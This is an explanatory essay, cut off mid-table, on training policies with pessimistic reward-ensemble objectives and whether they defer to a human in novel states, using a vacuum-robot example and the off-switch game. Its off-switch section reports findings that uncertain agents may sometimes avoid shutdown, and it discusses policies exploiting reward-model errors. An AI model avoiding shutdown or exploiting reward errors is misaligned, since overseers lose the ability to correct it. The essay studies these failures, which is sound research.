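# Whether policies trained under reward uncertainty respond to new uncertainty at deployment

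## Background: training a policy to be careful about uncertain rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a *policy* by scoring its actions and adjusting it towards those that scored well. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that takes in a situation (the *state*) and outputs an action. For a chatbot, the state is the user's prompt and the action is the reply. Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, or for most other things people want, so developers usually gather a limited amount of human feedback and use it to train a second network, the *reward model*, which scores actions by predicting how good they are.

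A reward model fitted to limited data will be wrong in some situations, and a policy trained hard against it tends to end up in them. Researchers have therefore tried training policies on a deliberately low estimate of the reward, so that an action whose value is uncertain scores worse than one whose value is well established. The uncertainty estimate comes from the reward model, which most systems don't use after deployment. It is therefore unclear how careful the policy will be in a *novel state*, one unlike anything in the training data of either network.

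### A vacuum robot and an unfamiliar rug

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) mentions a household robot that comes across a floor pattern it has never seen while vacuuming. Suppose an owner watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one in each pair, and the robot's makers fitted a reward model to those choices and used it to train the robot. The standard method, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 to be σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the model's scores for the clips and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts their difference into a probability. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the owner's choices most probable.

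Now the robot reaches a rug with long tassels, which none of the clips showed. It faces two kinds of uncertainty. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) explains the difference with a die. A player may not know which number will come up, and may also not know whether the die is fair. The first uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome itself. The second is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data and would be removed by more throws. The amount of dust under the rug today is a matter of chance, but the robot's uncertainty about whether the owner minds it driving over tassels is epistemic, since a few more clips would settle it.

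The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is a *reward ensemble*, several reward models trained separately on the same data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trains five with identical data and settings, varying only the random seed, which changes the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score and the order in which the model reads the data. The feedback leads the five models to give roughly the same scores on floors that appear in the clips, but nothing makes them agree on the tasselled rug. The spread of their scores serves as the estimate of uncertainty.

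Disagreement among reward models is a rough estimate of uncertainty, and it can be too low or too high. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models per task and found that their accuracy on familiar data differed by only about a percentage point on two summarisation tasks and a dialogue task. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 candidate texts, they disagreed more than half the time on two of those tasks. A useful estimate should show this kind of disagreement. But the same researchers also show a rambling, unresponsive reply that every model in an ensemble scored as good, so agreement can also mean a shared mistake. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) gave ten identically configured reward models one plain answer about who created Superman and got widely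 varying scores, which suggests that some disagreement is just noise from training.

### Three ways to score an action low

A *pessimistic objective* is a training objective that uses a low estimate of each action's reward. Write R₁, …, R_k for the scores that the k models in the ensemble give to an action in a given state. Three versions are common:

- **Mean minus spread:** mean(R₁, …, R_k) − λ · sd(R₁, …, R_k), where sd is the standard deviation and the number λ sets how heavily disagreement counts.
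- **Minimum:** min(R₁, …, R_k), the score from the least favourable model.
- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR):** the average of the lowest scores, say the worst tenth. For a continuous distribution of outcomes X, Brown and colleagues write it as CVaR_α[X] = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α[X]], where VaR_α[X] is the value that X falls below with probability 1 − α. An α of 0.9 therefore means averaging over the worst tenth.

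Some invented scores for the rug show what these do.

| | Vacuum over the rug | Go round it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from five models | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, −0.9 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Mean minus 1 × standard deviation | −0.21 | 0.13 |
| Minimum | −0.90 | 0.10 |
| Average of the worst two (CVaR, α = 0.6) | −0.10 | 0.13 |

The robot vacuums over the rug when its objective is the plain mean reward, but goes around it under all three pessimistic objectives. On a floor where the five reward models agree, the penalty nearly vanishes and the robot vacuums as usual, so in principle the caution barely hurts performance where it isn't needed.

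Whether the penalty uses the variance or the standard deviation can change what the robot does. Coste and colleagues subtract λ times the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and got their best results in one set of tests with λ = 0.5. With that penalty, vacuuming in the table scores 0.25 and going round scores 0.20, so the robot drives over the tassels. With the same λ on the standard deviation, it goes round, by 0.16 to 0.15. Taking the minimum score across the models avoids having to tune λ, but the result can only be as good as the least favourable model, and the method works only if the models share a scale. Comparisons don't give them one, because a model can add the same constant to its scores for every reply to a prompt without changing any predicted preference. Eisenstein and colleagues deal with this by adding a term to the fitting that pulls the sum of the two scores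 in each pair towards zero.

CVaR lies between the mean and the minimum. Mohammedalamen and colleagues approximate it by drawing N reward functions from the ensemble at each training step and improving the policy on the k under which it does worst. With k = N this is the ordinary average, and with k = 1 and a large N it approaches the worst case. The table uses the worst models for each action separately, whereas Brown and colleagues rank reward functions by the return of the whole policy, averaged over the states it is likely to visit, so the reward function that gives the policy its lowest return may still assign tassels a high reward.

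A policy that always assumes the worst can be too cautious. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway, and they propose trading expected return off against CVaR. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) works out the limiting case for a reward of the form r − α·u, where u is the estimated uncertainty and α is the weight on it. As α grows, r matters less, and in the limit the policy only seeks the lowest u. If u is accidentally low somewhere, the policy goes there, and no setting of α fixes that.

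Still, accounting for uncertainty can help a lot. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice among three actions in which the worst action had the noisiest reward estimate. A policy fitted to the estimates alone had a 39% chance of doing worse than picking uniformly at random. Taking the variances into account reduced that chance to 0.15%. Researchers have also tested pessimistic training on language models, with mostly favourable but incomplete results.

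### Why uncertainty should favour deference

A careful agent can go round the rug or ask the owner, and asking is often better. *Deferral* means handing the decision to a human or another overseer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small model to give the standard argument for expecting an uncertain agent to defer.

A robot has three options. It can act at once, which is worth U to the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot wants to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know U; it has only a belief about it. A rational human who knows U permits the action when U is positive and blocks it otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The best the robot can do without waiting is max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is

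E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to U = +1 (the owner wants the rug vacuumed) and 0.4 to U = −1 (the tassels will get chewed up). Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, a gain of 0.4, because the owner stops the robot whenever vacuuming would do harm. If the robot were instead certain that U = 0.2, acting and waiting would both be worth 0.2, so the gain from waiting comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty.

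This robot maximises plain expected value, without pessimism, and defers because the owner has information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an ordinary reinforcement learner can ignore uncertainty about its reward function, because replacing the distribution over rewards with its average leaves the behaviour unchanged. This assumes the agent can never learn more about the reward, which is false when a human can say no. A pessimistic objective penalises uncertainty even when there is nobody to ask. When the agent can ask, such an objective can favour deferral for a simpler reason, which is that the ensemble's reward estimates agree on the small fixed penalty for asking but differ on the rug.

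The calculation rests on the human knowing U and choosing accordingly. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever way the truth lies. Waiting is then worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e, which beats acting at once only if e is below 0.4. An owner who errs more often than that isn't worth consulting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the extreme with a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, they show that the gain is

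s² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction),

where "slope" is how sharply the human's probability of permitting the action rises with U, and "correction" is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of a human who responds to how good the action is, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the overruling were random. So, other things being equal, an agent of this kind ought to defer more where it is less sure. A robot that called the owner equally often about every floor would not be doing what the argument recommends.

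Later work has narrowed the claim, and uncertainty about the reward now seems necessary for deference but not sufficient. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is only boundedly rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave its switch enabled. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why an uncertain agent might still not defer: it might not value learning, or it might not be certain that it would learn our actual preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows, and finds that even an agent assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown.

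### Where the ensemble drops out

In the off-switch game, the robot can consult its belief about U when it chooses. A trained policy's situation is different, and the easiest way to see how is to follow the training pipeline. The pipeline used here is the early three-stage recipe for language models as Lambert describes it, with the reward ensemble of Coste and colleagues added.

1. Developers take a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on example answers, about 10,000 of them. This gives the starting policy.
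2. They collect human comparisons between pairs of answers, on the order of 100,000 prompts, and fit a reward model. For pessimistic training they fit several, which together form the ensemble.
3. The policy answers a fresh set of prompts. Every reward model scores every answer, a pessimistic formula turns the scores into one number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A further penalty usually keeps the policy close to its starting point.
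4. Developers release the policy. A user's prompt goes in and an answer comes out.

Step 3 uses the ensemble, but step 4 does not. Even in step 3, the policy receives no separate signal for uncertainty. With λ = 1, an answer with mean score 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3 gets a reward of 0.2, the same as an answer that every model scores at 0.2, and the training algorithm uses only that reward. Recipes in 2026 have many more rounds and sometimes merge several specialised models into one, but they still produce a policy that can run without a reward model.

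Deploying a policy without its reward source is normal practice well beyond language models. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, cite robots that learned to fold clothes and open doors using rewards measured by thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers. These robots can be deployed without that equipment. Vamplew and Foale say that an agent with a single objective needs no rewards after deployment if its environment is static and it has stopped learning. A robot that encounters a rug unlike any in training is arguably not in a static environment. The paper focuses on an exception, agents that balance several objectives and need a running total of past rewards as an input. For these agents, it suggests keeping a learned reward model after deployment.

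The memory and computation that an ensemble requires are also reasons not to keep it at deployment. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) criticizes ensembles for the extra memory and computation they need in training alone, and a deployed ensemble would use more with every answer. Some systems do run a reward model at deployment. In best-of-N sampling, as *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) describes it, the policy drafts N replies to each prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the top one. If an ensemble with a pessimistic score replaced that reward model, the system would measure its uncertainty afresh for every prompt.

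Without such a step, any caution has to come from the policy's own weights. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats deference this way. It generalises the off-switch game to an agent that chooses between acting and asking, and the agent's willingness to ask comes from a policy learned from rewards, with no built-in belief about the human's preferences. Whether such a policy asks at the right moments depends on what it learned in training. The vacuum robot may have learned to avoid all rugs equally. This *fixed caution* would look fine in any house whose rugs resemble the ones in the clips. Or the robot may have learned something closer to *state-dependent caution*, slowing down or calling the owner more readily wherever the five reward models would disagree if they were run. The two can be hard to tell apart on the training floors. The question is whether the policy still responds to uncertainty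 about the tasselled rug when it can no longer look that uncertainty up.

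## Why the training objective leaves behaviour in new states open

A pessimistic objective scores the vacuum robot only on the floors used in training. Fixed caution and state-dependent caution can get the same score on those floors, and when they do, the objective favours neither.

To see why, write m(s, a) for the mean-minus-spread score of action a in state s. For a policy π that picks a single action π(s) in each state, training maximises

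J(π) = the average of m(s, π(s)) over the training states s.

Two policies that pick the same action in every training state have the same J, because every term in the average is the same for both. This holds even if one policy calls the owner about every unfamiliar rug and the other drives straight over it. Changing λ or adding reward models doesn't distinguish them. The whole-policy CVaR of Brown and colleagues doesn't either, because it also leaves out states that the policy is unlikely to visit. In longer tasks, the policy's own actions affect which states come up, so the training states are the ones it reaches while learning, and states it never reaches contribute nothing to J.

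The weight updates also leave behaviour in new states open. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) covers methods, including policy learning, that train a network to predict the solutions to many similar optimisation problems. The gradient for such a network is an average, over the training problems, of the product of two factors: how the score changes with the network's output, and how the output changes with the weights. The tasselled rug was not in the training problems, so it has no term in that average. But all states share the same weights, so an update made on a bare floor also changes what the robot would do on the rug. The direction of that change depends on how the network generalises, which in turn depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the other training data.

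The other parts of the usual recipe don't determine behaviour in new states either. The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point is also an average over training prompts. Testing on held-out data can detect a policy that has memorised its training states, but the held-out states normally come from the same source as the training states. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gives examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. In each field, the same training procedure could return many models that did equally well on held-out data but behaved very differently in deployment. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats it as true by definition that an objective averaging over in-domain examples leaves performance outside the domain underspecified.

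In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) built a small reinforcement learning task in which an agent looks at a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is until it gets the answer right, losing a point for every wrong guess. They compared an agent trained with a standard algorithm with two variants, one that guesses at random after a wrong first answer and one that works down its list of candidates. All three do equally well on the training pictures. On new pictures, the standard agent sometimes gets the first guess wrong and then keeps repeating it, so it does worse than both variants. The uncertainty here is about the label of a picture, and no reward ensemble is involved, but the task shows that agents with equal training scores can differ in whether they make a sensible second guess.

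Training can also favour a habit that works worse in new states. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. Peeking through the enclosure windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. Reading the hand-drawn map works every time in the training zoos, because the robot has learned those maps, so training selects map reading. But if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, peeking would work better in new zoos. A vacuum robot faces the same problem if the reward models agree about every floor it trains on. Each call to the owner lowers its training score, and the benefit of knowing when to call would come only after training.

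### The amortization gap

The argument so far assumes that the policy is optimal for the training objective on the training states. Work on generating images provides a measure of how far a network falls short of this. A *variational autoencoder* models each image as generated from a short hidden code. Fitting the model requires, for every image, a distribution over the codes that might have produced it. Optimising the mean and variance of this distribution separately for each image is slow, so the usual shortcut is to train a single network, the encoder, that outputs the mean and variance for any image in one pass. This is called *amortized* inference because the computation used to train the encoder is spread over all the images.

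Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, define the *amortization gap* as

L[q*] − L[q],

where L is the training objective, q is the distribution that the encoder outputs for an image, and q* is the best distribution of the same form, found by optimising for that image alone. They measured the gap in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of log-probability. With the simplest form of distribution, it came to 1.3 on handwritten digits, 4.2 on pictures of clothing and 37.5 on simplified colour photographs. On the photographs it made up most of the total shortfall of 52.2. A larger encoder narrowed the gap on the digits and the clothing, to 1.1 and 3.1.

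A policy network takes the same shortcut. One could search for the best action afresh in every state, but a network that outputs an action directly is much faster. In a test by Amos on a simulated humanoid, the learned policy was about 1,000 times faster than solving the control problem from scratch. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, carried the amortization gap over to policies. For the pessimistic score used here, the gap in state s is

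G(s) = max over a of m(s, a) − m(s, π(s)).

The *re-planned action* is the action an agent would find by maximising the pessimistic objective in its current state with access to the reward ensemble.

Marino and colleagues estimated the gap in 100 states that the trained policy had visited while controlling simulated robots that hop, walk and run. In each state they took the policy's output, a distribution over actions, and adjusted its mean and variance with 100 steps of gradient ascent on the objective. The resulting improvement, their estimate of the gap, was small compared with the objective itself. Applying 50 such steps in every state at test time didn't noticeably change the policy's performance. More accurate optimisation did help during training, where it led the agent to try better actions and so collect better data.

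The result from Marino and colleagues is relevant here because their training objective was itself mildly pessimistic. It scored actions by the lower of two networks' estimates of long-run reward, which is exactly the mean of the two estimates minus one standard deviation. So a policy network can come close to a pessimistic optimum in familiar states, although the uncertainty here was about long-run returns and did not come from limited human feedback. The finding that closing the gap to the optimum brought little benefit may partly be due to errors in the value networks. Marino and colleagues point out that further optimisation can exploit such errors, and when they gave agents of a different design extra optimisation steps at test time, two of the simulated robots did slightly worse.

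Marino and colleagues also point out that an ordinary policy network, however accurate, can't follow a change in the objective because it receives only the state. Suppose the robot's makers collect more clips after release and refit the five reward models, which now disagree sharply about rugs. The robots already in people's homes would behave exactly as before. Marino and colleagues avoid this by giving the network the gradient of the objective while it is choosing an action. When they switched to a different kind of value estimate for one simulated robot, this design immediately performed as well as an agent trained on the new estimates.

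A novel state is a different problem from a changed objective. The reward models and the function m are the same as in training, but the policy never received feedback about m on the tasselled rug. It does receive the camera image of the rug, so it could respond correctly if it had learned the right relation between images and uncertainty. After a refit, by contrast, the image of a rug is the same and only the correct response is different.

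Small gaps in familiar states therefore do not limit G(s) in a novel one. Even new examples from the same source can widen the gap. Cremer and colleagues found that the encoder overfitted more than the rest of the model, and that a larger encoder could help on training images but become unsuitable for held-out ones. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues for limiting the encoder's capacity for similar reasons. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) assumes that a powerful encoder has no gap on its training data, then separates the two losses by computing the best distribution for each test image. On handwritten digits, most of the overfitting came from the encoder. These tests used new digits and new pictures of clothing, which are much closer to the training data than a tasselled rug is to a bare floor.

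### When always hedging stops being careful

A policy can have no amortization gap in training and still lose a lot in a novel state, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. The robot can vacuum at full power (the bold action), vacuum gently (the hedged action) or call the owner (deferral). In this example, λ is 1 and calling the owner has a guaranteed value of 0.25.

| | Training floors: mean − spread | Tasselled rug: mean − spread |
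|---|---|---|
| Full power | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Gentle | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 |
| Call the owner | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On the training floors, the best action is to vacuum gently. The policy learns to do so every time, scoring 0.5 with an amortization gap of zero. It looks cautious, since it turns down an action with a higher mean reward because the reward models disagree about it. On the tasselled rug, the reward models also disagree about the gentle setting. The best action there is to call the owner, which scores 0.25, but the policy still vacuums gently and scores −0.3, a loss of 0.55.

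Another policy might vacuum gently when the spread for that action is below 0.35, the point at which calling the owner becomes better, and call otherwise. A third might vacuum gently on familiar floors and use full power everywhere else. Both score 0.5 in training, as does the policy that always vacuums gently, but on the rug the second scores 0.25 and the third scores −0.5.

Increasing λ makes the policy more careful overall but no more responsive to the state, and over a wide range it increases the loss on the rug. At λ = 2, vacuuming gently is still the best action on the training floors, but the loss on the rug rises to 1.45. The loss disappears only when λ exceeds 3.5, and by then the policy calls the owner about every floor. When λ is below 0.5, full power is the best choice both in training and on the rug, so a policy that never changes its behaviour loses nothing. For every λ between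 0.5 and 3.5, the action that is best in training is the wrong one on the rug.

The loss of 0.55 is measured by the pessimistic standard, the one used in training because mean estimates are hard to trust where the reward models disagree. If the means for the rug were right, vacuuming gently would earn 0.6 on average and calling only 0.25, so someone who trusted them would have no complaint about the policy.

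### Learning the border instead of the uncertainty

The obvious remedy is to include some uncertain floors in training. If one training floor in ten has the numbers in the right-hand column of the table, a policy that always vacuums gently averages 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = 0.42. A policy that calls the owner on the uncertain floors and vacuums gently on the rest averages 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.475, so training now rewards a policy for changing its behaviour with the state.

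But suppose that all those uncertain floors also have a red border. A policy that calls the owner whenever it detects a red border also averages 0.475. On an uncertain rug without a border, it vacuums gently and loses 0.55, as before. On an ordinary mat with a red border, it calls the owner unnecessarily and loses 0.25. Neither mistake would show up on the training floors, where the policy's calls look like appropriate caution.

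Real cues would be less conspicuous than a red border. If most of the rugs on which the reward models disagreed came from one badly lit flat, the robot might learn to call the owner whenever the light is poor. *Predicting is not Understanding* describes the general problem that features that were predictive in training can become irrelevant or misleading on other data. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) makes the stronger claim that spurious signals usually bias the optimisation when training and deployment data differ. A network can also probably detect a red border more easily than the amount by which five other networks would disagree, so it would probably learn to use the border first.

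A few exceptions in the training data may not be enough to stop a policy from relying on the border. Suppose one in twenty of the uncertain floors has no border. Those floors make up 0.5% of the training set, and a policy that relies on the border loses 0.55 on each. Averaged over the training set, the loss is 0.00275, less than 1% of the policy's score of 0.475. A policy that responds to uncertainty now scores higher on the training objective, but only slightly, and a large network could make up the difference by memorising the exceptions.

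### Two different failures

When the robot keeps vacuuming over a rug it should have asked about, one of two things may have gone wrong. In an *estimator failure*, the reward models give similar scores for the rug even though the feedback doesn't justify this. In a *policy failure*, their scores would differ if anyone ran them, but the policy doesn't respond to that uncertainty. The table covers a state in which the owner's clips don't determine the right action.

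| Reward models, if run | What the robot does | What an outsider would find |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree | Calls the owner | Caution that the ensemble supports |
| Disagree | Vacuums gently as usual | Policy failure: the robot ignores a warning that the ensemble could have given |
| Agree | Vacuums gently as usual | Estimator failure: the ensemble gives no warning either |
| Agree | Calls the owner | Estimator failure, hidden by a policy that is careful for some other reason |

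Watching the robot shows only whether it calls or carries on, not which row applies. Running the reward models on the same rug shows whether they agree, which narrows down the possible rows. Agreement doesn't prove that the estimator failed, because on many rugs the reward models will agree for good reason, so somebody has to ask the owner to find out.

The robot may call even when the ensemble gives it no reason for caution. It may be reacting to a red border, in which case it will also call about harmless mats with red borders. Or the policy may have learned a useful sense of what is unfamiliar from other training data, and be responding to something the reward models miss. Its behaviour on a single rug isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

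The distinction also determines which repairs could work. Consulting the ensemble at deployment would correct a policy failure, because the reward models disagree and re-planning would take that into account. It would not help with an estimator failure, because the models show too little disagreement and re-planning would also choose to carry on. For example, every reward model in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble scored the rambling reply as good, so a system that consulted all of them before answering could still have sent it.

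### Could varied training teach a general response?

A policy could still succeed on the tasselled rug. The objective allows both policies that respond to uncertainty and policies that don't, and a network trained on enough different uncertain situations might learn the general rule because that is the simplest way to do well on all of them.

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) provides the best support for this idea. It distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, from ambiguity, where they aren't. In its example, a player chooses between two transparent boxes of coloured marbles and wins an amount that depends on the colour drawn. If the player hasn't been told what blue marbles pay, a box containing them is ambiguous. An agent averse to ambiguity considers several beliefs about the payoffs, values the box by the least favourable one, and so prefers a box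 whose payoffs it knows. Alternatively, it can do something close to deferral and switch to a default behaviour, such as stopping, when its beliefs differ too much.

Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that an agent can learn to be sensitive to ambiguity without anyone building this into its decision rule. Their method trains an agent with memory across many tasks and uses an ensemble to expose the agent to novelty. They compare this to taking advice from a committee whose members naturally disagree in novel situations, and learning from experience how to respond to the disagreement. They report that agents trained this way became sensitive to ambiguity in basic decision-making tasks.

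The committee result is good evidence that a network can learn a general response to disagreement. But an agent with a committee is given the disagreement directly, while the deployed vacuum robot gets only a camera image and would have to work out from it that its reward models would have disagreed. That is harder to learn, and the committee result doesn't show that a network can do it. The analogy also assumes that the members disagree when something is new, which is false whenever there is an estimator failure.

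Varied training could work without the ensemble at deployment only if it met three conditions. First, the uncertainty must vary enough to change the best action. In the worked example, the spread for gentle vacuuming must fall on both sides of 0.35, so the robot would learn nothing about when to call from floors with spreads of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Second, the robot must be able to call, or use some other safe fallback, during training. Third, uncertain floors must have little in common apart from being uncertain. If they share a border, a room or a kind of lighting that other floors lack, the policy can rely on that feature instead of the uncertainty.

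More variety only partly removes a further difficulty. An uncertain floor in the policy's training set is new to the reward models, but the policy may have trained on it thousands of times. At deployment the tasselled rug is new to both, so the policy has to detect that the reward models weren't trained on such a floor while processing an unfamiliar kind of image itself. Holding whole types of uncertain floor out of the policy's training would at least let researchers test whether it can.

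The network would also need an internal feature that rises and falls with the disagreement among the reward models. The policy doesn't receive the owner's clips as input, so its weights would have to store some summary of what the clips covered. The training signal only weakly encourages this, because it merges the mean and the spread into one number. A policy can learn which actions score badly without representing why, and a feature that tracks low scores in general would work just as well in training. On the rug, such a feature would help only if the reasons for low scores happened to carry over.

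A feature that tracks uncertainty accurately helps only if it affects the action, and keeps doing so when its value goes beyond anything in training. In some networks, the output drifts towards a constant in unfamiliar states, so the robot's behaviour there would depend on what that constant is. Amos gives a more general reason for doubt, which is that networks that predict solutions work best when the solution changes smoothly with the problem and the range of problems isn't too large. In the worked example, the careful choice jumps from vacuuming to calling as the spread passes 0.35, and the range of things that might turn up on somebody's floor is very large. A big pretrained model may have an advantage over a small network trained only on floors because it starts with features learned from far more varied data, but it still has to learn to connect those features to the decision to defer.

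Results from other amortized networks are mixed, and none directly concern caution. *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* (2022) trained networks to infer from data which variables influence which others. In the domain with linear relationships, performance hardly suffered when the test data differed from the training data, and in another domain some shifts improved it. *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps* (2026) trained a network to recover the rules that generate a fractal image. It concludes that this kind of prediction works best when test data reuse structure from training. However, on an external benchmark that broke several training assumptions at once, the network's output was still a useful starting point for further optimisation.

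How well a network handles a new task seems to depend largely on how the task differs from those in training. *Model of Models* (2026) compares a network that produces a specialist model for each new task with a method that adapts to each task by gradient steps. Both were trained on a family of sine waves. When the new waves differed only in height, the network extrapolated well and the adaptive method broke down. When they differed in frequency, both failed, though the adaptive method's errors were about half as large as the network's. The network failed with "confident wrongness, not abstention". A rug with longer tassels than any in training may be like a taller wave, so a policy that had learned to call the owner about short tassels might also call about long ones. A freshly varnished floor, with nothing like it in the clips, is more like a change of frequency, and the policy might not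 call.

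## Computing the careful choice in the new state itself

To find out whether the robot should have called about the varnished floor, somebody has to run the reward models on that floor. Doing so yields the re-planned action, the standard for judging the trained policy. With a handful of actions it takes four steps:

1. List the actions available in the state, including any way of deferring.
2. Run every reward model on every action.
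3. Combine each action's scores into one pessimistic number, with the same formula and settings as in training.
4. Pick the action with the highest number.

For the tasselled rug in the worked example, the re-planned action is to call the owner. Re-planning must use the same settings as training, because a policy trained with λ = 0.5 could look reckless when compared with a standard computed with λ = 2.

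The steps are harder in some systems. A language model can't list every possible reply, so it has to draft some and score them, and if none of the drafts expresses uncertainty, it can't choose to abstain. Continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joints, require a search by gradient steps like the one Marino and colleagues ran. In longer tasks, the score has to include what happens after the action, which requires a model of how the world responds.

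### The method of *Learning to Be Cautious*

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen and colleagues, final version October 2025) carries out this kind of computation on tasks simple enough that the cautious choice is obvious. In the first, an agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. Ten stand for the digits 0 to 9 and earn +1 if they match the image and 0 otherwise. The eleventh stands for asking for help and always earns +0.25. The agent sees only the action numbers, so it has to learn from the rewards that the eleventh is safe. The rewards are deterministic, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. The novel states are images of clothing and letters.

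The method works as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of 2,000 reward networks on the same 60,000 digits. Each takes in an image and predicts the reward for every action.
2. Choose the images that need a policy, and give each image its own list of action probabilities, random to begin with.
3. Draw N of the networks and work out how well the current policy would do under each.
4. Keep the k networks under which it would do worst and average their predicted rewards.
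5. For every image, calculate how much better each action would have done than the current policy under that average. This is the action's *regret*. Add it to a running total and shift probability towards the actions with the largest totals.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been 100 rounds, with fresh networks each time, and keep the last policy.

With N = 20, the 100 rounds use up exactly 2,000 networks. Each policy's name shows how pessimistic it is. 1-of-20 is the most pessimistic in the study, 5-of-10 is mildly pessimistic, and 10-of-10 follows the average.

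Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best pessimistic policy as the number of rounds grows. But the proof gives little assurance about these runs, because with eleven actions and 100 rounds its bound on the shortfall is about 1.6 at 95% confidence, and rewards in the task only range from 0 to 1. The better evidence is that the policies' value levelled off early and varied little across ten repetitions.

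### Digits, clothes and letters

The table gives the share of images on which each policy asked for help. The comparison policy uses a single reward network and picks the action with the highest predicted reward, with no pessimism. Its figures for letters and clothing are calculated from the ratios Mohammedalamen and colleagues report.

| | Familiar digits | Clothing | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
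| Single reward network | almost never | about 2% | about 1% |
| 1-of-20, optimised over all images together | under 2% | 29% | 6% |
| 1-of-20, optimised for each image separately | under 2% | 89% | 68% |

On the familiar digits, every policy in this task chose the correct label between 96.9% and 99.4% of the time. So the most pessimistic policy behaved almost normally where the reward networks had data, and asked for help on most of the clothing, which none of the 2,000 networks had trained on. The off-switch argument supports this kind of state-dependent caution.

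The letters that the per-image policy didn't ask about were mostly o, s, i, l, j and z, which look like digits. The networks presumably all treated an "o" as a 0. That is reasonable given the pixels, but if an "o" called for a different response from a 0, their agreement would be an estimator failure.

The agent asks for help when shown a picture of a boot because its networks' predictions differ for the ten digit actions but agree for the eleventh, asking for help. Mohammedalamen and colleagues attribute this agreement to the constant reward for asking. In their account, the simplest way for a network to fit a constant reward is to ignore the image. The weights that feed this output shrink towards zero, leaving a fixed prediction of 0.25 for any image. This explanation assumes that training favours small weights. The researchers set no explicit penalty on large weights in the digit experiments,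 so the preference would have to come from the training procedure itself.

If the explanation is right, an ensemble that hasn't yet learned which action is safe should produce no useful caution, and a test with less data supports this. Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the rewards, so that a network needs several examples to learn that asking for help always gives the same average reward. They trained the networks on 1%, 10% or 100% of the digits. With 1%, or 600 images, making the policy more pessimistic did not make it ask for help on novel images. With 10%, it did, and the effect was stronger than with the full data.

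Only the agent with the least data didn't become careful. This is because pessimism can only move an agent towards actions that the ensemble rates as safe, and with 600 noisy examples, the networks' estimates for asking for help were apparently uncertain too. A household robot might have the same trouble if its training included few calls to the owner. Another drawback is that the per-image 1-of-20 policy asked about more of the familiar digits when the networks had less data, about 9% with 10% of the data compared with 2.5% with all of it.

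### Why 29% became 89%

The same networks, images and algorithm produced both figures for clothing, but the networks that count as the worst in step 4 differ. When the method optimises for all 10,000 pictures of clothing together, it uses the network under which the policy does worst on average. That network may be quite favourable for one particular boot. When the method optimises for the boot alone, it uses the network that is least favourable for that boot.

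An example with two states and two reward models isolates the effect. Under one model, acting earns +1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the other model swaps these rewards. Deferring earns −0.5 in both states under both models.

| | State A | State B | Average |
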